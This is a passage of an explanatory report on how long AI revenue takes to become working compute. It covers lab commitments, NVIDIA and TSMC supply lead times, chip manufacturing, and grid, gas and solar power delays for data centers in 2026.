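# The delay between AI revenue and new computing capacity

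## How AI revenue leads to new computing capacity

Companies that develop large AI models, such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), need compute, meaning specialised chips, the data centers that house them and the electricity that runs them. The industry often measures compute by the power a site can draw, in gigawatts. Because compute takes a long time to build, an AI company that wants more next year must already have ordered most of it, based on a forecast of its revenue by then. Current revenue therefore mostly affects compute that will run later, while the compute running today depends partly on revenue forecasts made one to three years ago.

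When an AI lab sells more than it planned, its compute hardly changes at first. Anthropic described this in its S-1, the prospectus a company files with the US securities regulator before going public. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and in the meantime its stock of compute did not change with demand. Extra sales showed up as higher revenue per dollar of compute, which rose from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. When demand exceeded capacity, Anthropic rented compute on short terms, typically at a higher unit price.

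Unexpected revenue adds to computing capacity only if it changes an AI lab's forecast. If the lab treats the extra sales as a revenue signal, meaning new information about sales or demand that changes what it expects to earn, it raises its forecast and orders more computing capacity. The order then leads half a dozen other kinds of company to spend, though each has its own reasons to go ahead or hold back.

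### What each party must believe before it spends

The lab has to believe that the revenue will still be there when the new compute arrives, and for years afterwards. Its customers promise nothing of the kind. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that many of Anthropic's customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice, while Anthropic owes much of its compute bill however little its customers use. The company had revenue of $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Against that it has $900.9 billion in long-term purchase commitments and leases, about half of it due through 2030, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. (A commitment here is a contract or order that obliges a buyer to pay for chips, power, buildings or rented compute.)

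Most of the compute Anthropic uses belongs to other companies, such as hyperscalers (very large cloud companies like Amazon, Microsoft and Google) or neoclouds (newer companies like CoreWeave whose main business is renting out AI chips). A cloud company must believe that the lab will pay for the whole contract term, or at least that another customer will want the same machines. Take-or-pay contracts help assure it of payment because the customer must pay for delivered capacity whether or not it uses it. Anthropic has such a contract with Google, worth at least $114.5 billion by July 2033. Even so, cloud companies spend long before they receive rent. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays reporting by the Financial Times, puts the combined free cash flow of Amazon, Alphabet and Meta (the cash left after running costs and investment) at minus $45.2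 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with plus $36.4 billion a year earlier.

The cloud company buys chips from a designer, most often NVIDIA, which does not manufacture them itself and has to reserve factory capacity and components in advance. NVIDIA therefore has to commit money based on its customers' forecasts. NVIDIA (2026) reported that its inventories rose from $21.4 billion in January to $31.6 billion in late July, as it prepared to launch a new generation of chips. NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held in August, included the company's first revenue forecast for a full year ahead, which other companies can use in their own forecasts. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, explained that customers, shareholders and suppliers were all putting resources at risk and needed to plan from the same information.

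A chip manufacturer, such as TSMC in Taiwan or one of the three big makers of memory chips, takes a longer-term risk because it recovers the cost of a new plant only if the plant stays busy for many years. It therefore has to expect orders to outlast the current surge. Purchase commitments from chip designers cover part of that period, and NVIDIA's commitments fall mostly in their first three years.

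The developer's position is easier, because a tenant has usually signed a lease before construction starts. Sequoia Capital's *Steel, Servers and Power*, an investor's account from an earlier phase of the boom, describes the usual order. A developer buys land and power, then offers a large technology company a lease of 15 or 20 years. Once the lease is signed, the developer borrows the money and hires a contractor, and construction takes about two years. When it buys the land, the developer mainly needs to be confident that it will find a tenant.

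An electricity supplier has to believe that the data center will open and keep drawing power long enough to pay for new lines and generation, or that someone other than its existing customers will cover the cost. Who should pay is still in dispute. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, the US energy regulator, ordered all six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction to justify or reform their rules for connecting large users. Anthropic had promised in February to pay for all grid upgrades its own data centers need, but was still working out how to handle capacity it leases in existing ones.

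Lenders finance several of these parties. According to Sequoia Capital, those who lend against a data center judge whether the tenant, such as Microsoft, will pay its rent, and take no view on AI demand. This makes it harder to finance a data center for a young lab with no long record of paying. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute*, by the research institute Epoch AI, describes the remedy. Google and the chip company Broadcom, which both gain when Anthropic installs more of Google's TPU chips, agreed to cover part of the lenders' losses if Anthropic or its data-center partner Fluidstack stops paying. NVIDIA does something similar for neoclouds by guaranteeing a minimum revenue on part of a site. It expects labs that it supports with its own balance sheet to bring in roughly a quarter of its business next year, and it acknowledged on the call that some people will call this circular financing.

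Many companies link AI revenue to new computing capacity, but only some of them make their own forecast of AI demand. The lab does, and the largest cloud companies and NVIDIA do to a degree. Many of the others forecast whether a customer will honor a contract. If the lab's forecast is wrong, a lender who checked only the tenant's credit would have had little chance to notice.

### Five dates and the total lag

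The process that leads from a sale to working computing capacity has five dates. The months in the table are hypothetical and show how the separate delays add up.

| Date | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue signal | New sales or demand figures change what the buyer expects to earn | January 2027 |
| Revised forecast | The buyer writes the higher expectation into its plans | March 2027 |
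| Commitment | The buyer signs contracts that oblige it to pay | July 2027 |
| Delivery | The chips arrive at the data center | January 2029 |
| Productive use | The compute trains models or serves customers | April 2029 |

The total lag, from the revenue signal to productive use, is 27 months in this example. Noticing the demand, revising the plan and negotiating took the first six. The lead time, from ordering one input such as a chip, a transformer or a building to its delivery, took another 18. Getting the delivered machines to work took the last three, which included energization, the moment when a data center receives power and its installed chips can start. Chips can sit in a finished hall that has no electricity, so a delivery figure may overstate the compute in use. The pipeline is compute that somebody has committed to but that is not yet running.

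Anthropic told investors that it pays for compute, and records the expense, as the capacity becomes available. A lab's compute spending this year therefore reflects its expectations when it signed the contracts more than its current ones.

The lag can also be much shorter for one company than for the world. A lab can outbid the current users of chips that are already running and get its compute perhaps within weeks. This doesn't increase the world's total compute, which grows only when someone finishes a new data center and fills it with new chips. The shorter lag may still be the right one for questions about a single lab's finances.

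### A delay and a bottleneck

A delay moves output to a later date, while a bottleneck limits how much output there can be per year. Writers on AI compute often confuse the two.

Suppose the industry adds 10 gigawatts of compute a year, and at the start of 2027 AI revenue leads buyers to want 20 a year from then on. With a pure delay of two years, additions stay at 10 in 2027 and 2028 and then jump to 20. With a pure bottleneck, additions rise immediately to 13 a year but stay there, because suppliers can never deliver more.

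| Gigawatts added since the start of 2027, by the end of | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 |
| Two-year delay | 10 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
| Bottleneck at 13 a year | 13 | 26 | 39 | 52 | 65 |
| Both | 10 | 20 | 33 | 46 | 59 |

The delay creates a shortfall of 20 gigawatts, which then stays constant. The bottleneck's shortfall is smaller for the first two years, but it grows by 7 gigawatts every year and exceeds the delay's in 2029. If buyers had anticipated the demand and ordered at the start of 2025, the two-year delay would have caused no shortfall. Ordering early does not raise the bottleneck's ceiling of 13 gigawatts unless it also persuades a supplier to expand. That supplier must first build a plant, so over a long enough period a bottleneck becomes another delay, further up the supply chain.

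The figures for 2026 show both delays and a bottleneck. Huang said that land, power and building shells often have to be secured two or three years ahead. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that in October Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. The bottleneck appears in NVIDIA's forecast for its fiscal 2028, roughly the calendar year 2027. Its customers' forecasts implied growth of 100%, but the company expects about 70% because it cannot obtain enough supply. For every $100 of sales this year, customers would buy $200 next year and NVIDIA can deliver $170, so 15% of the demand goes unmet. Part of the 70% is higher prices, so the number of chips will grow by less. The 15% is also uncertain, because the customers' forecasts reach the public through NVIDIA, and customers who expect rationing have a reason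 to ask for more than they need.

### The scale in late 2026

A run rate scales recent revenue up to a full year, so a fast-growing company's run rate exceeds its revenue in any completed year. OpenAI told investors in September 2026 that its run rate was about $50 billion, according to the Russian-language report *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) gives the same figure for the end of November. Both are press accounts of private numbers. An unnamed person quoted by Bloomberg in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) put OpenAI's third-quarter revenue at $10 billion. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* cites a run rate of $65 billion for Anthropic, up from $47 billion at the previous count. That figure dates from before Anthropic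 made its S-1 public in late October, so outsiders had no audited accounts to check it against at the time. Anthropic gives its third-quarter revenue as $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion over a year. Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners as its revenue, while OpenAI counts only its share of some of them, so the two companies' totals are not strictly comparable. Spending is usually measured by capital expenditure, or capex, which covers long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and factories. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together planned $720–740 billion of capex for 2026, according to their guidance as of late October, which Fitzgerald compiled. NVIDIA expects capex by the five largest hyperscalers to reach nearly $800 billion in 2026 and $1.3 trillion in 2027, but this is a supplier's estimate of its customers' spending.

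In the third quarter, the four cloud and internet companies had over $210 billion in capital expenditures, while the two labs took in about $27 billion in revenue. The comparison is rough because the four companies have many other customers and uses for their data centers, and some of the spending is unrelated to AI. Still, the gap gives an idea of how much of the construction depends on future revenue.

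### Takeoff models and two questions

A takeoff model is a quantitative model of how fast AI capability grows once AI contributes substantially to AI research or to the economy. It typically includes a loop in which better AI speeds up research and faster research produces better AI. Compute affects this loop because it limits how large a model a lab can train, how many experiments its researchers can run and how many copies of an AI system can work at once. Research already uses a large share of compute. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.9 billion of the $8.9 billion Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use, and at most 27% to serving customers. Some models add an economic loop, in which AI earns revenue and the revenue buys more compute. The speed of that loop depends on how long it takes to turn revenue into working chips.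 Assuming that revenue buys compute immediately overstates the speed, while assuming a fixed two-year delay understates it if buyers forecast well, because they will have ordered before the revenue came in.

How should takeoff models represent the delay between revenue and compute? If revenue growth stalls while compute ordered when growth was faster is still under construction, what happens to the companies' finances, the amount of compute and AI progress? There is some reason to ask the second question now. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI's run rate did not grow between the end of September and the end of November, and that its quarterly performance was running nearly 20% below the company's projections. Two months are too few to establish a stall, but a buyer that ordered compute based on those projections will have to pay for it whether or not growth has stalled.

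## How long it takes to make more AI chips

Making more AI chips takes some months if existing production lines have room, but years if manufacturers must build another line first. The lines were full throughout 2026, so a buyer could get extra chips soon only if another buyer got fewer or if manufacturers got more out of their existing equipment.

### From a wafer to a working rack

An AI chip begins as part of a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. TSMC, which makes chips designed by NVIDIA and many of its competitors, builds up the circuits on the wafer layer by layer. On its January and July earnings calls, TSMC did not say how long this takes, but its inventory gives a rough estimate. In the July call, *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC reported 87 days of inventory. This is the value of everything in stock, from raw silicon to finished chips, divided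 by the daily cost of goods sold. It suggests that a wafer spends about three months at TSMC. The true time for an AI chip could be longer, because the figure is an average over all products and counts half-finished wafers at only part of their final cost.

The next step is packaging, in which the manufacturer mounts the processor and its memory side by side on a shared base so that data can move between them quickly. TSMC has not given a separate duration for this step, and in 2026 the shortage of packaging lines mattered more than the time a chip spent on them. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, said in July that packaging capacity was so tight that it limited his customers' growth. He welcomed competing packaging methods because customers who used them could buy more of TSMC's wafers. TSMC can move some of its budget between wafer equipment and packaging equipment, depending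 on which is scarcer. NVIDIA is also paying for expansion at other packaging companies. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* (2026) reports an agreement worth almost $3 billion with Amkor and further billions for SPIL.

High-bandwidth memory, or HBM, consists of memory chips stacked on top of each other and placed next to the processor. NVIDIA buys memory from three large makers (Samsung, SK hynix and Micron) and contracts for supplies years ahead. Its disclosures are clearer about how scarce memory has become than about how long a stack takes to make. In August NVIDIA told investors that memory prices had risen more than it expected and would rise further in 2027. Making more HBM also requires more production from TSMC. *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) lists the bottom layer of HBM stacks among the products that use TSMC's 3-nanometer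 process. (Names such as 5-, 3- and 2-nanometer refer to successive generations of manufacturing technology, and newer generations have smaller numbers.) Memory and processors can therefore compete for the same production lines.

Finally, an assembler combines processors, memory, networking and cooling in a rack. NVIDIA began production shipments of its newest system, Vera Rubin, in August 2026. By 25 October, the system had brought in nearly $20 billion in revenue, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). NVIDIA's largest customers needed about a month of work at their own sites to get the racks into production, half as long as for the previous generation. That month doesn't include assembly in the factory. Still, such a fast launch suggests that assembly is not the slowest step once the parts exist.

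NVIDIA's inventory in late July equaled about four months of its cost of sales, which gives an idea of how long the steps after wafer production take in total. Adding TSMC's 87 days implies roughly seven months from raw wafer to shipped system, for a buyer whose chips already have a place on the production line. The usual figure may be lower, because NVIDIA was stocking up for the Vera Rubin launch at the time. Estimates from accounting data like this are precise enough to tell months from years, but not four months from eight.

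### Building another factory

On the April call, Wei said that TSMC needs two to three years to build a new factory and another one to two years to ramp it up. The ramp lasts from the first sellable wafers to full output, while engineers install the remaining machines and increase the share of chips that work. A new factory therefore produces its first chips after two to three years and reaches full output after three to five.

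Chip designers also need years to prepare. In TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said that the company now starts working with customers at least two to three years in advance because its processes have become so complex. A designer needs about that long to learn a new process and design a product for it, and then another one to two years to bring the product to high volume. Much of this work can happen while the factory is being built, so the total delay is shorter than the sum of the two periods. But the preparation time makes it hard to escape a shortage by switching manufacturers. Wei said that a wholly new process takes five to seven years to go from the start of development to high-volume production.

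TSMC's current additions to 3-nanometer capacity, listed in the table, illustrate the general rule. AI is the main reason for them. The October dates come from *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese report on that month's investor call.

| Factory | State of the project | Volume production |
|---|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | New plan in April 2026 | First half of 2027 |
| Arizona, second factory | Building complete by January 2026 | Third quarter of 2027 |
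| Japan, second factory | Construction under way in January 2026 | 2028 |
| Tainan, further factory | New plan in October 2026 | First half of 2028 |

Even on an accelerated schedule, the Arizona factory will start volume production at least a year and a half after its building was complete, because TSMC still has to install and test the machines. By January, TSMC had moved the date forward to the second half of 2027, and in October it settled on the third quarter. It seems that strong demand can shorten the wait by some months.

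The Tainan factories look much faster. The April plan leads to volume production in about 9 to 14 months, and the October plan in 15 to 20. Most likely TSMC had started work before it told investors, or could use existing buildings and services at the site. Measuring from the public announcement understates the lead time.

Wei said in April that TSMC had historically stopped adding capacity to a process once it reached its target, but had made an exception for these factories because of AI demand.

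### What TSMC's 2026 spending will add

TSMC spent $29.8 billion on capital expenditure in 2024 and $40.9 billion in 2025. In January 2026 it planned to spend $52–56 billion that year. In April it expected to spend near the top of that range, and in July it raised the plan to $60–64 billion. It kept that plan in October, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026).

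An analyst on the January call asked whether the higher spending would narrow the gap between supply and demand in 2027. Wei answered that it would add almost nothing to output in 2026 and only a little in 2027. He said the spending was for 2028 and 2029, when he hoped the gap would narrow. By the same reasoning, the $8 billion TSMC added in July can hardly affect how many chips exist in 2027.

Capex also grows faster than capacity. Wei attributed the July increase to higher demand and higher equipment prices. Each new process is more expensive too. TSMC's finance chief said that building capacity for a given number of wafers per month requires substantially more investment at 2 nanometers than at 3. Only part of the budget pays for AI chips. TSMC assigns 70–80% to advanced processes, which also serve smartphones and other products, and 10–20% to packaging, testing and related work.

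TSMC's longer-term plans are bigger but less firm. It has nearly 25 construction projects under way, 张 reports, and expects to spend significantly more in 2026–2028 than in the previous three years. 聯合新聞網's *整理包／「掌握每一個機會」產業景氣風向球 台積電法說會八大重點一次看* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of the October call, adds that TSMC expects its 2-nanometer capacity to more than double in 2027. The company has given no capex figure for 2027, but analysts forecast $75 billion on average. In July it announced a further $100 billion of investment in Arizona, but Wei declined to give a firm schedule because the timing would depend on the market and customer demand. A takeoff model should not count such an announcement as capacity on its way, since TSMC can still slow the investment.

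Existing factories can produce somewhat more even when they look full. In January TSMC forecast that its revenue would grow by close to 30% in 2026, and by October it expected 44%. The later forecast implies about 11% more revenue than the first, in a year when the new capex adds almost no output. TSMC has converted 5-nanometer equipment to make 3-nanometer chips, shifted work between processes and raised the productivity of its lines. Some of the extra revenue probably comes from higher prices or a more expensive mix of products. One analyst estimated in January that the average price of a TSMC wafer had risen by about 20% a year for two years, so wafer output grows much more slowly than revenue.

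Chipmakers can also give AI chips a larger share of their existing factories' capacity. High-performance computing, which includes AI chips, rose from 55% of TSMC's revenue in the last quarter of 2025 to 66% in the second quarter of 2026, while smartphones fell from 32% to 22%. Smartphone sales are seasonal, which explains part of the change, but as the AI share grows, there is less capacity left to shift.

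### Why Wei questioned his customers' customers

TSMC has to decide to build a factory years before it can know whether anyone will need the chips. In January, when an analyst brought up worries about an AI bubble, Wei replied, "I'm also very nervous about it." He said that investing $52–56 billion carelessly would be a disaster for TSMC.

TSMC's direct customers are chip designers such as NVIDIA. TSMC can see from their orders what they want to buy, but the orders will last only if cloud companies keep buying the designers' chips, and cloud companies will do so only if they expect to earn enough from AI. The revenue expectations that justify a TSMC factory are therefore those of its customers' customers. When a cloud company rents its machines to an AI lab, the revenue that ultimately pays for them is the lab's, which is another step removed from TSMC.

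Wei therefore spent three or four months talking to his customers and then to the cloud companies they supply. He said the cloud companies showed him evidence that AI was helping their businesses grow and improving their financial returns. One told him AI had helped its social media business. He also checked whether they could afford their plans and concluded that they were "very rich". When he asked about electricity, one said it had planned its power supply five or six years earlier and that TSMC's chips were the bottleneck.

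This check was sensible, but it is limited evidence of demand in 2028 and 2029. The cloud companies could show Wei what AI had earned them so far, while he was deciding whether to build factories that would open two or three years later. They also wanted TSMC to build more, and TSMC would bear most of the cost of an empty factory. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta remain large and profitable, but by the third quarter of 2026 their combined income no longer covered the cost of what they were building. When asked whether the chip industry could have three to five good years in a row, Wei said he did not know, although he expected AI demand to last for many years.

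By July, Wei had described a second check. TSMC makes its own estimate of total demand, which is lower than the sum of its customers' plans. Wei believed that each customer told him the truth about its demand, but said that "all the truth together is not a truth" because chief executives are aggressive and their plans add up to more than the market will need. For example, several rivals might each honestly expect to win the same business. Customers may also inflate the total by placing duplicate orders when chips are scarce. TSMC also checks the progress of data centers, down to their buildings and racks, to make sure that its chips will not end up in storage.

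Wei's caution is one cause of the shortage. If TSMC had built enough to meet all its customers' forecasts combined, it would have more capacity now but a greater risk of empty factories later. A takeoff model that converts expected AI revenue directly into chips leaves out TSMC's discounting of these forecasts. The size of the discount is unknown because TSMC does not publish the forecasts it receives.

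### How far ahead NVIDIA orders

NVIDIA's supply commitments, which cover components and manufacturing capacity, give a more precise measure of how far ahead the industry orders. The total was $119 billion at the end of April 2026 and $279 billion one quarter later. By 25 October it had reached $390 billion, Tom's Hardware reports, with payments spread over the following years:

| NVIDIA's fiscal year | Approximate period | Payments |
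|---|---|---|
| Rest of 2027 | November 2026 to January 2027 | $69 billion |
| 2028 | February 2027 to January 2028 | $203 billion |
| 2029 | February 2028 to January 2029 | $92 billion |
| 2030 and later | From February 2029 | $26 billion |

About 70% of the total is due by January 2028. If NVIDIA spreads the payments evenly within each year, the average dollar is due about a year after the October count. This suggests that NVIDIA orders much of its supply a year or so ahead and a smaller part two or three years ahead. Payment dates are only a guide to delivery dates, since a buyer may pay a supplier in advance to help it expand. NVIDIA's finance chief, Colette Kress, said in November that the company could make such prepayments.

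The total value of NVIDIA's orders rises when the company orders further ahead, but also when it orders more parts for the same year or pays more for each. The jump from $119 billion to $390 billion within six months therefore does not mean that NVIDIA now orders three times as far ahead. The company attributed the latest increase, of $111 billion, mainly to memory agreements that run for several years. These agreements do extend how far ahead it orders, but their value also reflects the steep rise in memory prices.

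NVIDIA seems to have ordered most of what it needs for fiscal 2028 before the year has begun. If so, new AI revenue in 2027 will have little influence on how many chips NVIDIA ships that year, unless its suppliers find extra capacity. NVIDIA reported revenue of $115.8 billion for its third quarter and forecast $130 billion for the fourth, so revenue in fiscal 2027 should come to about $420 billion. In November it expected growth of about 75% in fiscal 2028, which would bring revenue to around $735 billion. At the profit margins it forecasts, the goods behind those sales would cost it about $200 billion, close to the $203 billion in purchase commitments that fall due that year. The close match is partly a coincidence, because some of those purchases will go into products that NVIDIA sells later, and its cost of sales includes more than supplies.

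### What the growth forecast reveals about supply

In August, NVIDIA forecast growth of about 70% in fiscal 2028, less than the 100% that its customers' forecasts implied. The 100% is an interpretation of Kress's statement that those forecasts "point to our growth doubling next year". The phrase is ambiguous, but analysts on the call understood it as demand growth of 100%, and Jensen Huang, who was chief executive until November, did not correct them. He told one of them that growth without supply limits would be "a lot higher" than 70%.

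If the customers' forecasts are right, the difference is evidence of a supply limit. In August, NVIDIA expected supply to hold it back until at least the end of fiscal 2028. But the limit can move a little. In November, NVIDIA raised its forecast by five percentage points, to about 75%, citing stronger demand and additional manufacturing capacity that it expected to secure. That increase is worth about $20 billion in revenue, so three months of work with suppliers can matter.

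It is unclear which input sets the limit. When an analyst asked Huang to rank the constraints, including memory, wafers, power and buildings, he replied that the entire supply chain was challenged. This is a serious gap for a takeoff model, because a shortage of packaging equipment might end sooner than a shortage of wafers or electricity.

A limit in dollars is also a poor guide to the amount of compute. Huang put NVIDIA's revenue opportunity at about $25 billion per gigawatt of data center for its Blackwell systems and $40 billion for Vera Rubin. If NVIDIA sold only Blackwell systems in fiscal 2027 and only Vera Rubin in fiscal 2028, and its revenue grew 75%, the systems it sold would equip just 9% more gigawatts than the year before. The real mix is less extreme, and each gigawatt of Vera Rubin does far more computing, up to 30 times as much by NVIDIA's own measure. The same revenue forecast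 can therefore mean slow growth in compute measured in gigawatts but very fast growth measured in computing done.

The forecast also doesn't give the length of the delay. The same amount of demand could go unmet whether a chip took three months to make or three years. Measuring the delay requires the dates of individual orders and deliveries, which companies rarely publish. An announcement in August came close to providing them. Amazon's cloud business planned to install 2 million more NVIDIA processors, starting that quarter and continuing until about July 2028. The first processors would arrive almost at once and the last nearly two years later, so the deal has no single lead time. The announcement also doesn't include when Amazon and NVIDIA agreed on the quantities, or how long NVIDIA had already been reserving the supply.

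Chip supply will be limited in 2027 because factories take years to build. Most of the wafer capacity available that year results from decisions TSMC made in 2025 or earlier, when its annual capex was at most two-thirds of the 2026 level. Its customers were already short of chips, but the current forecasts for AI revenue did not yet exist. If TSMC responds to demand at the end of 2026 by starting another factory from scratch, Wei's figures imply that the factory would produce its first chips around 2029 and reach full output between the end of 2029 and the end of 2031.

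## How long it takes to supply power and build data centers

A data center usually takes 12 to 18 months to build, but connecting it to the electricity grid often takes two and a half to five years. A company that starts both at the same time will probably wait longest for power, while one that reserved its power years ago may be waiting for chips instead.

### From empty land to working chips

A developer first needs land and permits. Jensen Huang has said that companies often secure land, power and building shells two or three years ahead, which is a rough guide to how long this takes. An average permit time would be misleading, because local opposition can end a project as well as delay it. More than 1,000 US communities tried to introduce temporary bans or other restrictions on data centers in 2026, according to Financial Times research cited in Hindustan Times' *America's $10 trillion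 AI data centre boom faces delays*. Outside the US, Scotland has frozen planning permission for new hyperscale sites, and South Korean officials want developers to get the consent of most residents within 200 meters, according to The News International's *Data centre backlash hits $42bn of Europe projects*.

The developer also asks for a grid connection. The utility studies whether its network can carry the extra load, then builds whatever is missing. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) estimates the wait from records kept by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government laboratory. Between 2018 and 2023, the median time from first request to operation ranged from two and a half to five years, depending on the grid region. These records cover power plants that supply electricity to the grid, because no equally good records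 exist for data centers that draw electricity from it. The times also include building the power plant. The wait for a data center could therefore be shorter or longer.

Some projects get no grid connection. Data center executives told the Financial Times that regulators were refusing to connect some projects unless they supplied their own power. In Amsterdam, a developer sued the Dutch grid operator for refusing it a connection, according to Oil Review's *Дата-центри стають окремим джерелом мережевого ризику* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Guardian reporting.

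The site also needs a substation, with transformers that lower the grid's voltage to a level the data center can use. Newkirk and colleagues note that transformers and high-voltage circuit breakers often have backlogs of several years. In TechTarget's *Beautiful insanity*, Jason Eichenholz, the head of Relativity Networks, gives a higher figure of five to eight years for transformers. His company makes optical fiber, so his figure is weaker evidence than a transformer manufacturer's order book would be. Tariffs worsen the shortage in the United States. According to *Des images satellites et prises par des drones révèlent d'importants retards*, a French article on construction delays, developers there cannot import enough transformers, switchgear and batteries from China. A developer can order transformers while waiting for the utility's approval, so the two waits overlap.

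Construction takes 12 to 18 months, according to the data company Sightline Climate, cited in Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). Workers install the cooling system during the same period. This work requires many electricians and pipefitters, who are scarce. The Greek site Infocom reports that the shortage has raised labor costs by up to 30%.

Installing and testing the chips takes only about a month for NVIDIA's largest customers. But the chips also need power, and it is hard to tell from outside whether a building has it. In *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures*, SynMax, a company that analyzes satellite images, describes flying a drone with a thermal camera over a 50-megawatt data center in Vineland that should have started in October 2025. The cooling equipment covered the roof but gave off no heat, so the chips could not have been running.

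### Power without the grid

To avoid waiting for a grid connection, some developers generate electricity on site. Gas turbines are an obvious choice because they run day and night and take up little land, but they also have waiting lists. Newkirk and colleagues cite waits of four to seven years in 2025, depending on the model. *AI for AI* (Crosier, Onghai and Sircar, 2026) gives five to seven years as of September 2026. A developer who orders a turbine today could wait longer than for a grid connection. Those who got turbines quickly had usually ordered early, rented them or used spare ones, and the supply of rental and spare turbines is limited.

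Solar panels with batteries take about two years to build, including permits. The developer must install enough panels to charge the batteries and enough batteries to last through the longest cloudy spell, so the cost depends heavily on local weather. A dry site in Colorado and a foggy one in northern California can get nearly the same sunlight over a year, but the power costs $0.21 per kilowatt-hour at the Colorado site and $0.61 at the California site.

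Fuel cells make electricity from gas by a chemical reaction instead of burning it. Newkirk and colleagues left fuel cells out of their comparison, but suggest that they could cover the few hours that solar power and batteries cannot. This would take far fewer fuel cells than running a whole site on them.

| Source of power | Time until it runs | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | 2.5–5 years, longer in some regions | Queue, network upgrades, possible refusal |
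| Gas turbines | About 4 years, or 3 if turbines arrive early | Turbine deliveries |
| Solar panels and batteries | About 2 years | Land and long cloudy spells |

The four-year estimate for gas is optimistic. Newkirk and colleagues assume that the turbine arrives after 36 months, the fastest delivery any manufacturer had reported. The plant takes 40 months to build, but workers can do 70% of that while they wait for the turbine. The remaining 30% takes 12 months, for a total of 48. If the turbine took five years to arrive, the total would be six years.

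High electricity prices may not bring in new power plants quickly, according to Crosier and colleagues. A power plant is expensive, takes years to build and has no other use, and nobody knows how many of the planned data centers will open. Each new plant also lowers the price of electricity, which reduces what its owner earns from older plants. In the researchers' mathematical model, an owner can maximize revenue in some cases by building no more plants, even while demand is still growing. Recent figures from PJM, which runs the grid in 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, DC, fit this explanation. Its forecast of demand for 2028–29 rose by about 2 gigawatts, mostly because of data centers, but an auction in July 2026 attracted only about 0.5 gigawatts of new supply for that year.

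### What a year of waiting costs

In November 2026, Newkirk and colleagues published a study of "speed to power", the time until a site has electricity, and when it makes sense to pay more to shorten it. They modeled a site with 100,000 NVIDIA H100 chips, an older model, at 4,317 locations across the continental United States. Such a site needs up to about 131 megawatts. For each location, they designed the cheapest gas plant and the cheapest solar system that could run the chips for 99% of the hours in a year, and compared both with the local grid.

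The usual way to compare sources of electricity is to divide the lifetime cost by the energy delivered. The study adds the value of the computing that the chips could have done while they waited for power:

$$\text{adjusted cost} = \frac{\sum_t (C_t + V_t)/(1+r)^{t+0.5}}{\sum_t E_t/(1+r)^{t+0.5}}$$

Here $C_t$ is what the developer spends on power in year $t$, $E_t$ is the energy delivered, and $r$ is a discount rate of 7%, which makes later costs and energy count for less. $V_t$, the value of lost compute, is the number of chips times the hours they stand idle times $2.40, the price of renting an H100 for an hour in May 2025. The reasoning is that a company whose own work was worth less than that would do better to rent out its chips.

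A company that expects to rent out 100,000 chips at $2.40 an hour each loses $2.1 billion in revenue for each year of delay. The chips and their servers draw about 91 megawatts on average before cooling, or 0.8 billion kilowatt-hours a year. In West Texas, solar power for the site costs $0.27 per kilowatt-hour, or a little over $200 million a year, so a year's delay costs about as much as ten years of solar power. Grid electricity in Houston costs only $0.055 per kilowatt-hour, but the company can afford to pay five times as much for power that comes a year or two earlier.

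The grid is generally the cheapest source of power if the value of lost compute is ignored, but including it makes solar panels and batteries cheapest at 85% of locations and the grid cheapest at nearly all the others. If gas plants take three years rather than four, solar is cheapest at 55% of locations, gas at 35% and the grid at 9%. These figures assume a solar system that supplies the chips with direct current, which costs 18% less on average than one that converts the electricity to alternating current and back.

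Several of the study's assumptions favor solar. The study assumes developers can buy the land without delay, although the panels need hundreds or thousands of acres and many communities already object to the data center buildings alone. Some of the direct-current equipment is not yet on the market, and nobody has tested a complete system of this kind above 100 megawatts. The study also favors the grid in one way, by leaving out the cost of upgrading the network for a large new customer.

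The choice between solar and the grid also depends heavily on the rental price of chips. At the median location, solar beats the grid only if an H100 rents for more than $1.61 an hour. If the price fell by a third from $2.40, the grid would be cheaper at about half the locations, and companies would have much less reason to pay extra for speed.

A more basic problem with using these results to forecast compute is that the calculation assumes the chips are already bought and could be working elsewhere. That is reasonable for a single company with chips on order. For the world as a whole, however, early power adds $2.1 billion worth of computing a year only if the chips would otherwise have stayed idle. If chips are scarce, they will be running at some other site, and the company that gets power first has mainly taken compute from a competitor. The study also assumes that each project faces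 the full wait, although a company that applied for a connection in 2021 may have little of it left.

### How late the projects are

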